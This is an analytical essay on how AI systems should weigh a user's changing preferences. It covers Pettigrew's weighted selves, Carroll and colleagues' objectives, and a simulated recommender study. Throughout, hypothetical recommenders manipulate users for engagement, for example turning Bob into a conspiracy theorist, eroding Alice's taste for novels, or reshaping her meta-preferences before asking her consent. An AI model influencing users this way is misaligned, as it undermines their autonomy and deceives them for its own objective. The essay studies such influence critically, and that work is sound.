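Pettigrew argues for a weighted average on the grounds that a compromise shouldn't be further from the selves than it has to be. We can plot each self's ratings of the two lives as a point, with the rating of the life with a child first. Alice now is at (4, 6) and Alice as a parent is at (8, 3). A cautious designer might give each life the lower of its two ratings, which puts the compromise at (4, 3), 3 units from present Alice and 4 from the parent. A weighted average that gives present Alice 0.64 of the weight is at about (5.4, 4.9), which is closer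 to both, at 1.8 units from present Alice and 3.2 from the parent. By a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, for every compromise that isn't a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to both selves. The theorem concerns straight-line distance, and Pettigrew gives separate arguments for measuring disagreement that way. But the cautious designer may be trying to protect whichever self does worse, and closeness to both selves is irrelevant to that aim.

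Pettigrew averages the utilities of Alice's different selves but takes all the probabilities from her present self. Her selves all want true beliefs, so none has grounds for complaint if she uses her current best estimate of the probabilities. But they don't all want the same life, so a self would have grounds for complaint if she ignored its values.

Averaging utilities separately from beliefs can give different answers depending on how much detail we use to describe the outcomes. Suppose Maura and Noni can stay at home, which both rate at 0, or see a film called *Washington*. Maura would rate a biography of the president at 3 and a political drama at −5, while Noni's ratings are the reverse. Each is 75 per cent confident that the film is the kind she likes, so each values the outing at 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1. If we average those values, they should go. But if we treat seeing a biography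 and seeing a drama as separate outcomes, the average rating is −1 for each, so they should stay at home.

Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. A person can treat this as an ideal, but a designer who has to list a model's variables would need to know in advance what every later version of the user might care about.

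### How much should each self count?

Pettigrew thinks rationality puts almost no limits on how much weight a person gives to the preferences of their different selves, so he offers considerations that the person might take into account. These develop Parfit's idea that we have reason to care more about the selves we are more closely connected to.

One such connection is sacrifice. Pettigrew imagines Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to educate her and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let that hope tip a close decision. Blandine, who has lost interest in music, likewise owes her place at university to earlier selves who stayed at home to practise and study. Pettigrew concludes that she must give their wishes some weight, and more weight the more they gave up. However, he doesn't count an effort as a sacrifice if its purpose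 was to be repaid later. This excludes many efforts, since most people who practise an instrument for years do so because they want to play it.

Shared memories and beliefs also connect a person's present and future selves, and they usually become fewer as we look further ahead. This would justify giving distant selves less weight. The philosopher Arif Ahmed objected in 2018 that such discounting is irrational. Alice will forget much of what is on her mind now within the next hour, but a year from now, one more hour will make almost no difference to how much of it she remembers. If her concern for her later selves follows her memories, it will fall steeply at first and then level off, which is the pattern that makes a hyperbolic discounter reverse her plans.

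People whose preferences reverse can spend money and gain nothing. Suppose in the morning you would pay a little to see *Hamilton* instead of *In the Heights*, and in the afternoon you would pay a little to swap back. You would pay twice and end up with a ticket you could have had for free. Pettigrew replies that you can be open to such a loss without choosing badly, because you may never meet anyone who offers you both trades, and no other set of preferences would serve you better in every situation you might face. This is a fair reply for someone choosing theatre tickets, but it is less reassuring for the user of an app that can detect when her preferences reverse and offer her both trades every day.

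Selves can also be connected by similar values. Pettigrew raises this to address a problem with equal weights. Suppose a woman can campaign against an oppressive government or learn to love it. Her past, present and future selves would each rate the reformed society at 5. Her past and present selves rate the unreformed one at 2, but her future self would rate it at 12 if she learned to love it. With equal weights, campaigning is worth 5 and giving in is worth (2 + 2 + 12)/3, or about 5.3, so equal weights favour giving in. He therefore suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are far from one's present values, and perhaps none to a self who has come to value oppression.

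In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) tests this suggestion on two people with pension schemes. Fernando now wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that when he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. If he gives more weight to the self whose values he now shares, he will commit the money. Fernanda's values will change in the opposite direction. By the same reasoning, she would commit the money to portraits, although she will later wish she had given it away. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later self because its values are morally better.

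The theory allows her to do so, which is the basis of Burri's main criticism. Almost any choice maximises a weighted average under some set of weights, so the theory gives limited practical guidance. Burri doubts that any decision theory could do much better. A list of considerations may be enough for a person thinking over a decision, but a developer has to specify numerical weights.

### Weighing Bob's two selves

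Neither Pettigrew nor Carroll and colleagues work out what weights would do in Bob's case, but the calculation is short. Let w be natural Bob's weight and 1 − w influenced Bob's, and suppose that both evaluate every step, whichever of them exists at the time. Natural Bob gives each conspiracy theory −100 and influenced Bob gives it 100, while they give inaction 10 and −100. The scores per step are:

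$$\text{always show them: } -100w + 100(1-w) = 100 - 200w$$

$$\text{do nothing: } 10w - 100(1-w) = 110w - 100$$

The two are equal when w is 200/310, or about 0.65. The system should leave Bob alone if w is higher and convert him if w is lower.

This answer depends on how the two sets of ratings are scaled, so a designer can't settle the matter just by deciding whether natural Bob deserves about two thirds of the weight. If we multiply all of influenced Bob's ratings by ten, he still prefers the same outcomes and would accept the same gambles, but the switch now comes at 2,000/2,110, or about 0.95. We could instead set each Bob's worst rating to 0 and his best to 1, which also leaves their preferences unchanged. Showing the theories then scores 1 − w and doing nothing scores w.

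| Scale of the ratings | Weight above which the system leaves Bob alone |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.65 |
| Influenced Bob's numbers multiplied by ten | 0.95 |
| Worst rating 0 and best rating 1 for each Bob | 0.50 |

A designer who gives natural Bob a weight of 0.8 would therefore protect him on two of these scales and convert him on the third. The weight has no definite meaning until we know how a point for one Bob compares with a point for the other.

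### Can the selves share a scale?

Pettigrew thinks the strength of a desire is a real psychological quantity. Stronger desires cause stronger hopes and greater disappointment, and people will take bigger risks to satisfy them. We can therefore measure a desire's strength by the gambles a person would accept, as with the struggling artist's ratings. But Alice's choices between gambles show only how she compares outcomes with one another, not whether her best outcome matters as much to her as another self's best outcome matters to that self.

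One proposal is to assume that the best and worst things each self can imagine have the same value for every self. Pettigrew objects that imagination would then change how good things are. Someone who thinks up ever more horrible tortures keeps extending the bottom of his scale, which raises the rating of everything else, including a lemon ice cream.

Another proposal, from John Harsanyi, relies on empathy. Alice would imagine being each self in each situation and decide which combination she prefers. This is hardest in the cases where we need it most, and Paul argues that we can't do it at all for the selves we would be after a transformative experience.

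A third approach is to find a preference that the change hasn't affected. If becoming a parent hasn't changed how much more Alice likes chocolate than vanilla, that difference could serve as a common unit for measuring her preferences before and after, although the two scales could still have different zero points.

Pettigrew's own solution is to have people compare changes in their ratings with differences between their earlier ratings. Alice used to rate a parent's life at 4 and a childless life at 6. When she is older, she might say that her rating of a parent's life has risen by twice that difference, which puts it at 8. If she can make the same kind of judgement about the childless life, the two judgements together fix the unit and the zero of her new scale relative to her old one.

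People compare the strength of their past and present preferences in ordinary conversation. A woman may say that she cares about promotion much less than she did at thirty, and her friends will understand her. She also remembers what she did and felt at that age, which gives her evidence about her earlier self that she lacks about a stranger. This supports rough comparisons between earlier and later selves when the person has changed gradually and remembers the earlier self well.

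It gives weaker support for comparing Bob's selves. Influenced Bob would have to remember accurately how much he used to dislike conspiracy theories, and his conversion may have altered the memory. Natural Bob can't make the comparison in advance, because he has never been influenced Bob. A system that gains from a particular answer could also influence how Bob remembers his earlier self. Any comparison is therefore likely to be rough, but a designer choosing w near a switching point would need a precise one.

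### When the system decides which selves exist

Combining one person's preferences over time resembles combining the preferences of different people, but Carroll and colleagues point out that it is harder when the system can influence the preferences it combines.

So far, we have counted the ratings of both of Bob's selves whatever the system did. Under Pettigrew's rule, only the selves who exist in a given life rate it. If the system does nothing, influenced Bob never exists and the score is natural Bob's 10 per step. If it always shows the theories, the score is 100 − 200v, where v is the weight of the natural self who existed at the start. The switch to doing nothing comes at v = 0.45 instead of 0.65, because influenced Bob's objection to inaction no longer counts.

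Suppose we also give every moment's self an equal weight. If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories for ten steps, he has his natural preferences at one step and influenced preferences at the other nine. The weight v on his natural self is therefore 0.1, and showing the theories scores 80 per step. By converting Bob at once, the system replaces nine selves who would have objected with nine who approve. Over a hundred steps, his original self has a hundredth of the weight.

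Giving more weight to selves who share Bob's present values would help if the system met him before he became a conspiracy theorist. If it met him afterwards, the same rule would favour the values of influenced Bob and help to keep him a conspiracy theorist.

If the system affects which selves exist, their rating scales need a common zero as well as a common unit. For a fixed group of selves, a common unit is enough. Suppose we add 50 to all of influenced Bob's original ratings. When both Bobs always have a say, each option gains the same amount and the switch stays at 0.65. When only existing selves have a say, the score for showing the theories becomes 150 − 250v while inaction still scores 10, so the switch moves from 0.45 to 0.56.

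A designer could stop the system from affecting the weights by fixing them in advance for a set list of selves. But then preferences that nobody ever has can count against an option. In the earlier calculation, inaction loses points because it would displease an influenced Bob who doesn't exist and whom the system could easily avoid creating. The designer also has to decide which of the many people Bob could become to include.

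### How reward learning already combines selves

Developers who pool judgements from different people or moods are already weighing them, usually without choosing any weights. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the data leave out something that affects the judgements, such as who is judging, standard reward learning from comparisons ranks the options by a form of Borda count. This Borda count scores each option by its average chance of winning when compared with the others.

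Suppose Alice compares three dinners and every pair comes up equally often. In 60 per cent of the comparisons, she is determined to eat well and ranks salad first, burger second and pizza third. In the other 40 per cent, she is tempted and ranks burger first, pizza second and salad third. The data don't record which mood she was in for each comparison.

| | Wins against salad | Wins against burger | Wins against pizza | Total |
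|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Burger | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Pizza | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Alice chooses salad over a burger 60 per cent of the time, but the burger gets the higher reward because its total is higher. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these figures puts the burger's reward about 0.3 points above the salad's, so the model predicts that she will choose the burger over the salad 58 per cent of the time. Without the pizza, the salad would have had the higher reward, even though Alice prefers the burger to the pizza in both moods.

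When the Bradley–Terry model is fitted to a set of choices, the option that wins most often gets the highest reward. This is because the best fit makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, and options with higher rewards have more predicted wins.

The result shows how far ordinary reward learning is from Pettigrew's weighted average of utilities. If determined Alice minded the burger ten times as much but made the same choices, the learned rewards would not change. Her 60 per cent share of the weight comes from when the developers happened to collect the data. If Alice uses a product mostly when she is tempted, it will collect more comparisons from that mood and so give it more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each option, so that developers can treat a wide range as a sign of hidden disagreement, though they still have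 to decide what to do about it.

### Selves with different degrees of patience

Alice's selves may also differ in how much they care about the future. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies MDPs in which one system acts for several parties, each with its own reward function and discount factor. The system maximises the sum of their discounted rewards.

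In their example, two people own a hotel that earns each of them 3 million dollars a year. Renovating it would cost each of them 1 million in the year of the work, and afterwards each would earn 6 million a year. The patient owner values each year at two thirds of the year before, and the impatient owner at one third. Their payoffs, in millions, depend on how long they wait:

| Years before renovating | Patient owner | Impatient owner | Sum |
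|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The patient owner would renovate at once and the impatient one never would, but the sum is highest if they wait two years. The impatient owner's discounted stake halves each year relative to the patient owner's. By the third year, the cost of renovating hardly matters to the impatient owner, while the patient owner still cares about the later income.

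The best policy therefore depends on the date, even though the hotel is the same each year. In an ordinary MDP with a single discount factor, the current state is enough to determine the best action. Bahmani and colleagues prove that with several discount factors, the system must also count the steps so far, but needs no other memory. They give an efficient method for finding the best such policy, provided that the discount factors aren't extremely close together. Finding the best policy that ignores the date is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist.

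These results apply most directly to motives that persist side by side, such as Alice's planner and doer. If both are always present and have fixed rewards, a designer can treat them as the two owners and include any weights by scaling their rewards. Bahmani and colleagues also cite Silviu Pitis, who showed in 2023 that when one agent combines several discount factors, no ordinary reward function, which depends only on the current state and action, can represent the combination.

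The results don't cover Bob's conversion, because the list of parties is fixed and the system can't create new parties. Adding the payoffs also assumes that they share a common scale, which is easier to accept for two owners' dollars than for two selves' ratings.

Even Alice's planner and doer differ from the owners in another way. The owners discount everything from the day the plan begins, so the impatient owner's influence fades, whereas Alice's doer is just as impatient every evening. If the owners recalculated the sum each year, treating that year as the start, they would always find it best to wait two more years and would never renovate. An assistant that carried out the original plan in the third year would be following the weights Alice's two sides had at the start and going against the sum of their preferences that day.

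## Can a system help without taking sides between the selves?

Weighing one self's preferences against another's requires a common scale, and designers rarely have one that is precise enough. Carroll and colleagues describe three objectives that instead start from what would have happened to the person without the system, using the inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, as the baseline.

### Using the preferences a person would have had anyway

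Alice's preferences would change even if she had no assistant. Natural-shifts reward evaluates each step by the preferences she would have had at that time if the assistant had done nothing:

$$U(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta}P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The inner sum covers every cognitive state θ Alice could have been in at step t and weights each by its probability. Suppose Alice, left to herself, would have a 70 per cent chance of still caring about her health next year. If the Alice who cares rates a burger at −10 and the Alice who doesn't rates it at 5, each of next year's burgers scores 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 5 = −5.5. The assistant can't raise this score by changing Alice. But the calculation adds ratings from two selves, so those ratings must still be on a common scale.

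Natural-shifts reward allows progress that initial reward can block. Training on Charlie's initial preferences rewarded the therapy chatbot for continuing to encourage his unhealthy patterns of thought. If he would have come to question those patterns on his own, natural-shifts reward evaluates the later conversations by his later, more critical preferences.

It also does better when the system meets Bob after his conversion. If left alone, Bob would return to his natural state at the second step, so influenced Bob evaluates only the first of ten steps. The best policy is to show him one conspiracy theory and then stop, which scores 100 + 9 × 10 = 190. However, this works only if the system plans once. If it replans at every step from Bob's current state, every plan begins with one more conspiracy theory, so the system never stops showing them.

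The objective can still harm people, because the preferences it uses may belong to a version of the user who will never exist. Without his assistant, Derek would keep dreaming of being a poet and never become one, so the assistant evaluates every step by the ambitious Derek's preferences and pushes him into a life he comes to hate. The clickbait reader fares no better than under a path-specific objective, because the system again scores every article as a trusting reader would.

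A system that optimizes natural-shifts reward also won't help people become better than they would have been without it. Diana would have stayed tired on the couch, so the trainer judges every nudge by her tired self's preferences and leaves her there.

### Allowing no influence at all

Constrained real-time reward forbids the system to influence the person and then maximises real-time reward within that limit:

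$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[U_{\text{real-time}}(\xi)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)=P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here $U_{\text{real-time}}(\xi)$ is the total real-time reward, and $\xi^\theta$ is again the sequence of cognitive states the person passes through. The main objection to real-time reward was that a system could create a self who is easier to please. The constraint rules that out, so Derek doesn't become a poet and the reader gets ordinary news. The system can still do anything that leaves the person's cognitive states as they would have been. For example, Alice's assistant might find a cheaper supplier for the salad she already buys.

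The constraint is so strict that it forbids an action that changes the probability of some later mood by one in a thousand. A person's cognitive state also includes her beliefs, so even answering Alice's question about salt could violate the constraint. Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy under each objective for Bob, Derek, Diana, the reader of clickbait and the man who wants to drink more water. Under constrained real-time reward, the best policy is inaction in all five cases, if showing ordinary news counts as inaction.

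The constraint also forbids changes that almost everyone would welcome. Rescuing the hiker with hypothermia would clear his head, and that is influence.

### Requiring every self to agree

The third objective, ParetoUD, allows influence if it leaves no possible self worse off than inaction would. As before, $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward that a policy π can expect when $R_\theta$ scores every step. A policy must first be "unambiguously desirable", which is what UD stands for:

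$$V_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

The system must choose a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass this test. This means that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the others.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the rule with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to take up either career, or do nothing and leave Taylor stuck. The stuck Taylor likes both careers equally, while the cook would choose cooking and the teacher would choose teaching. All three think that staying stuck is the worst outcome. These made-up numbers fit that description:

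| | Do nothing | Encourage cooking | Encourage teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 4 | 8 |

No single policy is best for all three selves, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But both careers are better than inaction for all three, so both pass the first test and inaction fails the second. Neither career rules out the other, because the cook would be worse off teaching and the teacher would be worse off cooking. Under ParetoUD, the system should therefore influence Taylor, but it may choose either career.

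The rule needs no comparison between selves because it only compares numbers in the same row. If we added up the columns instead, cooking would win by 19 to 16. If we then multiplied the teacher's row by ten, teaching would win by 88 to 55, although Taylor's preferences would be the same. ParetoUD gives the same answer with either set of numbers.

The rule ignores how much each self would gain or lose, so it can't choose between the careers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a further rule could share the gains fairly among the selves. Some of these rules would again need a common scale.

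A bigger problem is that every self has a veto. Over ten steps, natural Bob rates inaction at 100 and a single conspiracy theory at −10, so he vetoes any policy that might show him even one. That leaves only inaction, even though influenced Bob would gain 200 points from each conspiracy theory. The result would be the same if natural Bob lost only a tenth of a point. A designer might want to overlook losses that small, but would need a scale to decide which losses are small.

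Every self that some policy could produce has a veto, even if the system would never choose that policy. If the system could also turn Taylor into someone who slightly prefers being stuck, that self would veto both careers. So the more ways a system has of changing people, the less ParetoUD may allow it to do for them.

Carroll and colleagues write that the first test guarantees no harm to any self, but this is true only in a limited sense. In the example of the man who wants to drink more water, ParetoUD lets the assistant frighten him about dehydration, because both his calm self and his anxious self would rather he drank two units than one. The anxious self rates two units at −5 and would rate one even lower. Each reward function compares amounts of water at a fixed level of anxiety, and none compares anxiety with calm. So no self can object to the anxiety, even though the man's own rating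 of his situation falls from −1 to −5.

### A recommender that stays close to safe preferences

Carroll and colleagues also tested a reward related to natural-shifts reward in their 2022 recommender study, which introduced the method described earlier for inferring and forecasting hidden preferences. They trained the neural network on 7,500 simulated ten-step histories and kept another 2,500 for testing.

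A forecast that starts from users' current preferences may start from preferences the old recommender has already pushed to an extreme. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate a user's initial preferences from their later choices. A third network uses that estimate to simulate how the user's preferences would have developed under a different recommender from the beginning.

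The study picks out two "safe" courses that a user's preferences could take, which probably wouldn't go too badly, and treats departures from them as suspect. It doesn't try to define good changes. In the first course, the user's initial preferences never change. In the second, they develop as they would under a recommender that shows items at random. The ideal for the second course would be a user who could take in all the available content and choose freely, but nobody can collect data on such a user.

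The study measures the distance from a safe course by how much more the user values the chosen items than the safe version of that user would:

$$D=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[x_t\cdot u_t-x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

$x_t$ is the item chosen at step t, $u_t$ represents the user's preferences under the recommender being tested, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ represents their preferences on the safe course. Subtracting both distances from engagement amounts to rewarding a weighted sum of three values for each item: its value under the user's current preferences, under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they would have had with random menus. The experiments weighted the three equally.

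In the simulation, each item and each user's preferences are directions on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a user starts at 130 degrees and would have drifted to 80 with random menus, but the recommender has moved them to 270. An item at 270 is worth 1 by their current preferences, −0.77 by their initial preferences and −0.98 by their random-menu preferences, a total of −0.75. If the recommender had left them at 130 and shown them an item at 130, the total would have been 1 + 1 + 0.64 = 2.64.

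The simulated users follow a model adapted from the economist Douglas Bernheim and others, in which people partly choose their own preferences. They expect future menus to look like the present one and tend to adopt preferences that such menus would satisfy. Their preferences start at around 130 degrees. Carroll and colleagues made users more predictable near 80 degrees and especially near 270. When offered one item worth 1 and another worth 0, a user at 270 picks the better one 98 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent at 80. Predictable users produce more engagement, so a recommender gains by moving people to 270, whereas random menus mostly lead them towards 80.

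The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated interactions. The myopic recommenders considered only the next choice.

| Value of the chosen items | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
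| By random-menu preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement and moved its users' preferences into one region, far from where they had started. Judged by users' initial preferences, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. With the penalty, users' preferences stayed much closer to both safe courses.

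Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but 5.28 is 30 per cent below 7.49, and few platforms would consider that slight. The penalised recommenders learned to maximise the sum, so a high sum shows that the training worked, but not that users were better off. In fact, the long-horizon recommender with the penalty served its users' initial preferences (6.21) better than the ones they had at the time (5.28), and users could fairly object to that.

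These recommenders learned from the simulated users themselves. Carroll and colleagues also trained and tested recommenders on an estimated model of the users, as a real platform would have to. The true sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. Estimates from the model put the two in the right order, but gave 7.17 for the recommender without the penalty, more than twice its true value. A platform relying on the model would have picked the safer recommender but underestimated how badly the other one served its users.

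The simulation shows that the method can work if preferences change in roughly the way it assumes. It can't show that real recommenders change people's preferences in this way, because Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would gain by doing so. They expect real preferences to be more complicated and to depend on people's beliefs about the world. The simulated users also had to pick something from every menu, so none of them could close the app.

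### What counts as doing nothing?

Random menus are a questionable default for a platform that has to show something. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find the idea of penalising the wrong kind of change promising but criticise using random menus to define natural change. A random menu also depends on what the platform stocks. The simulation spread its items evenly around the circle, but if a third of a real platform's videos promoted conspiracy theories, about a third of its random recommendations would too. Bob might then become a conspiracy theorist, and the change would count as natural.

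The choice of default can reverse ParetoUD's answer. Suppose Bob's feed shows conspiracy theories at every step unless the system intervenes, and the designer treats this as inaction. Influenced Bob rates the default at 1,000 over ten steps and loses 200 for each conspiracy theory the system leaves out. He vetoes every change, so the only policy left is to show them all. Natural Bob would gain from any reduction, but his veto cannot force a change. ParetoUD avoids weighing the two Bobs against each other, but it favours whichever one prefers the default.

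Kanwal and Tran think the right baseline depends on context. For an educational system, they suggest comparing the pupil's development with how the pupil would have developed with a human tutor. This makes more sense than a comparison with no teaching, but the designer then has to decide what a good tutor does. In response to such worries, Carroll and colleagues say that designers should be especially cautious about influence where inaction is hard to define. That is sensible advice, but a designer who follows it still has to pick a baseline.

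### Does natural change deserve authority?

"Natural" here means only "without this system", so Bob's natural development includes the effects of advertising, friends and every other app. If he uses two video apps, each app's baseline includes the influence of the other's recommendations as part of his natural development.

Kanwal and Tran accept a baseline of no intervention for limiting manipulation, but think it is not enough when people's existing preferences lead to harms such as addiction, discrimination or violence. For example, someone becoming addicted to gambling would, if left alone, want to gamble more each month. Natural-shifts reward would evaluate an assistant's help by those growing desires, and under constrained real-time reward the assistant could not weaken them. ParetoUD does better because it uses the natural course only as a baseline to improve on. If even the addicted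 self would prefer to stop, as many addicts do, the assistant may help the person stop.

People may also welcome changes that would never have happened without the system. If someone uses a music app to acquire a taste for jazz, the recommender causes the change, but, as Ashton and Franklin point out, the user wants it. A penalty for leaving the natural course would apply to this change just as it does to Bob's conversion.

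### Is a rule that usually recommends inaction useful?

Kanwal and Tran expect that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and conclude that robustness makes alignment trivial unless we add a view about which changes are good. Their claim that inaction always satisfies the rule is too strong. Inaction always passes the first test, but it fails the second whenever every self would accept something better, as in Taylor's case.

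Their prediction is plausible, though. Carroll and colleagues compare the objectives in five cases. ParetoUD recommends inaction in four of them, again counting ordinary news as inaction, and in the fifth it recommends frightening a man into drinking more water. Taylor's case comes out well because all the selves want to stop being stuck.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, but reply that if a system can do nothing that all of a person's selves would accept, its developers should ask whether to build it at all. This is a good reply for a new video feed, since nobody is much worse off if the feed never exists. It is less convincing for a therapy chatbot, whose users come to it hoping to change, and it fails for the hiker. If we give him Bob's numbers, his confused self vetoes the rescue, and not building the rescue robot would also leave him in the snow.

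ParetoUD may be more useful as a check on a proposed policy than as a training objective. If a policy fails the first test, the developers can identify which self would be worse off than under inaction and consider whether that self's objection should count. In the video feed example, that self is the Bob who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories, and in the rescue example it is a man confused by the cold.

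## Which ways of changing a user's preferences are acceptable?

A rule against all influence would forbid teaching and therapy. Suppose a teacher assigns Maya a series of long novels. She finds them dull at first, but by the end of the year she loves them. Alice loves long novels, but a video app trained to hold her attention shows her short, fast clips every evening. After a year, she finds novels dull and prefers the clips. Kanwal and Tran describe a similar harm from recommenders trained for immediate enjoyment.

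Neither Maya nor Alice has come to believe anything false. Their preferences have changed by the same amount, and both are pleased with the result. Yet most people would welcome the teacher's influence on Maya and object to the app's influence on Alice. Even someone who thinks clips are as good as novels may dislike how the app changed Alice. A useful test should distinguish the two cases.

### Would the person approve afterwards?

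Nudges steer people by changing how their options are presented, without removing any. Under a test proposed by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, a nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes this to mean that the person would approve of the nudge afterwards if she had plenty of time, all the relevant evidence and no errors in her reasoning. This approval is hypothetical, so nobody has to ask her.

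In his example, a library cafeteria lists its healthy dishes first because people tend to choose what they see first. A customer who wants a long and healthy life would probably be glad of this. The nudge passes the test only if she is glad of it as well as the meal, since some people would rather make their own mistakes.

To apply the test, we also have to decide what counts as an error. Suppose a nudge leads an employee to pay £200 a month into her pension instead of £140. If she cares little about her retired self, her answer may depend on whether we treat that attitude as irrational and remove it. Pettigrew thinks we should nearly always use the person's own view of what is rational.

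Maya's teacher passes this test, but so does Alice's app. The test may protect Bob, if he would give up the conspiracy theories once he saw all the evidence. It doesn't protect Alice, because her new taste doesn't depend on a mistake. L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself raised this problem for transformative experiences. If a government nudged a man who wanted to stay childless into adopting, he might well be glad afterwards, but only because the nudge had made him a parent and becoming a parent had changed his values.

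The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has shown that "I'll be glad I did it" can be a bad reason even when it is true. In Pettigrew's version of one of her examples, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and be glad she had that child, but this is no reason to conceive now.

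An obvious repair is to require approval both before and after. Alice would have objected beforehand, so the app fails. But Maya may have had no wish to love novels, in which case her teacher fails too. The repaired test can also approve of changes that leave someone much worse off. Pettigrew imagines a man who rates two lives as follows:

| | Life as a parent | Childless life |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 128 | 120 |
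| Afterwards, if he adopts | 12 | 8 |
| Afterwards, if he doesn't | 128 | 120 |

He prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so a nudge towards adoption passes. But the nudge would leave him with a life he rates at 12 when he could have had one he rates at 120.

Pettigrew's alternative still requires approval at both times, but approval now depends on the weighted average of selves that he recommends for decisions in general. Suppose the man gives his present self three quarters of the weight. Adopting is then worth 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, which is less than 120, so the nudge correctly fails the test.

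Nudging the man who wanted to stay childless towards adoption can also pass Pettigrew's test, even though Pettigrew starts from the intuition that this nudge is illegitimate. Suppose the man now rates a childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would rate parenthood at 128 as a parent. With the same weights, adopting is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, which is more than 12. The nudge passes as long as he would also give the most weight to his current self once he was a parent. If he would rate parenthood below 24, it would fail. Alice's app would also pass if it made her enthusiastic enough about clips. The result therefore depends on comparing the strength of different selves' preferences, which designers can rarely do precisely.

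The weights in this test must be the person's own. A nudger could estimate them from what she says, her past choices and how similar people choose. Many people have never decided how much their future selves should count. For them, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only on strong evidence that they would choose weights that support it. He doesn't want a government, or perhaps any actor with great power over people's lives, to choose their aims for them. A company whose app serves a large part of the population seems to be such an actor. Pettigrew admits that the knowledge his test requires is hard to get.

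### Preferences about how preferences change

Another approach is to ask users whether they want the change. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would affect a user's preferences and ask for her consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, so he might welcome an app that helped him like them. Maya might consent if she wished she were a reader, while Alice would refuse.

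People also care about how their preferences are changed, and Franklin and colleagues call these attitudes "preference-change preferences". Alice might not mind if a friend persuaded her to read less, but might object to an app that wore down her patience. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that subliminal influence interferes with people's autonomy because they can't understand why they have the preferences it gives them.

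However, Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences and then change her other preferences with her permission. For example, the app could spend a month showing Alice clips that mock people who read novels, and then ask whether she minds losing her taste for novels. Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish. This stability should make the strategy slower, but they leave open how hard it would be.

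A designer could prevent it by always using the meta-preferences Alice had at the start, but this would cause lock-in. If she decided on reflection that her devotion to novels was snobbish, the app would still have to protect that devotion. A better rule would accept her new meta-preferences only if they arose in a way that her old ones allowed. She could then change her mind after a good argument, but a change caused by the mocking clips wouldn't count if she would have objected to them.

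Even this rule depends on meta-preferences, which children often don't have. Maya may have no opinion about whether she should become a reader or how a teacher may try to make her one. Adults' meta-preferences may also be weak or badly thought out. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

### Judging the means of influence

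Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She thinks legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new values are better. For example, Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz and goes to concerts until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that worships it and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. They end up with the same taste, but Daniel directed the change himself and could have stopped at any time.

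Alice's case falls between these two. She can close the app whenever she likes, but its design makes that hard. The test works less well for Maya, who can't stop the lessons because she has to go to school. Ammann accepts that the account still needs testing on parenting and education. People sometimes give up control on purpose, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food. If her tastes improved as a result, the change would be her own doing, even though she had made it harder to stop.

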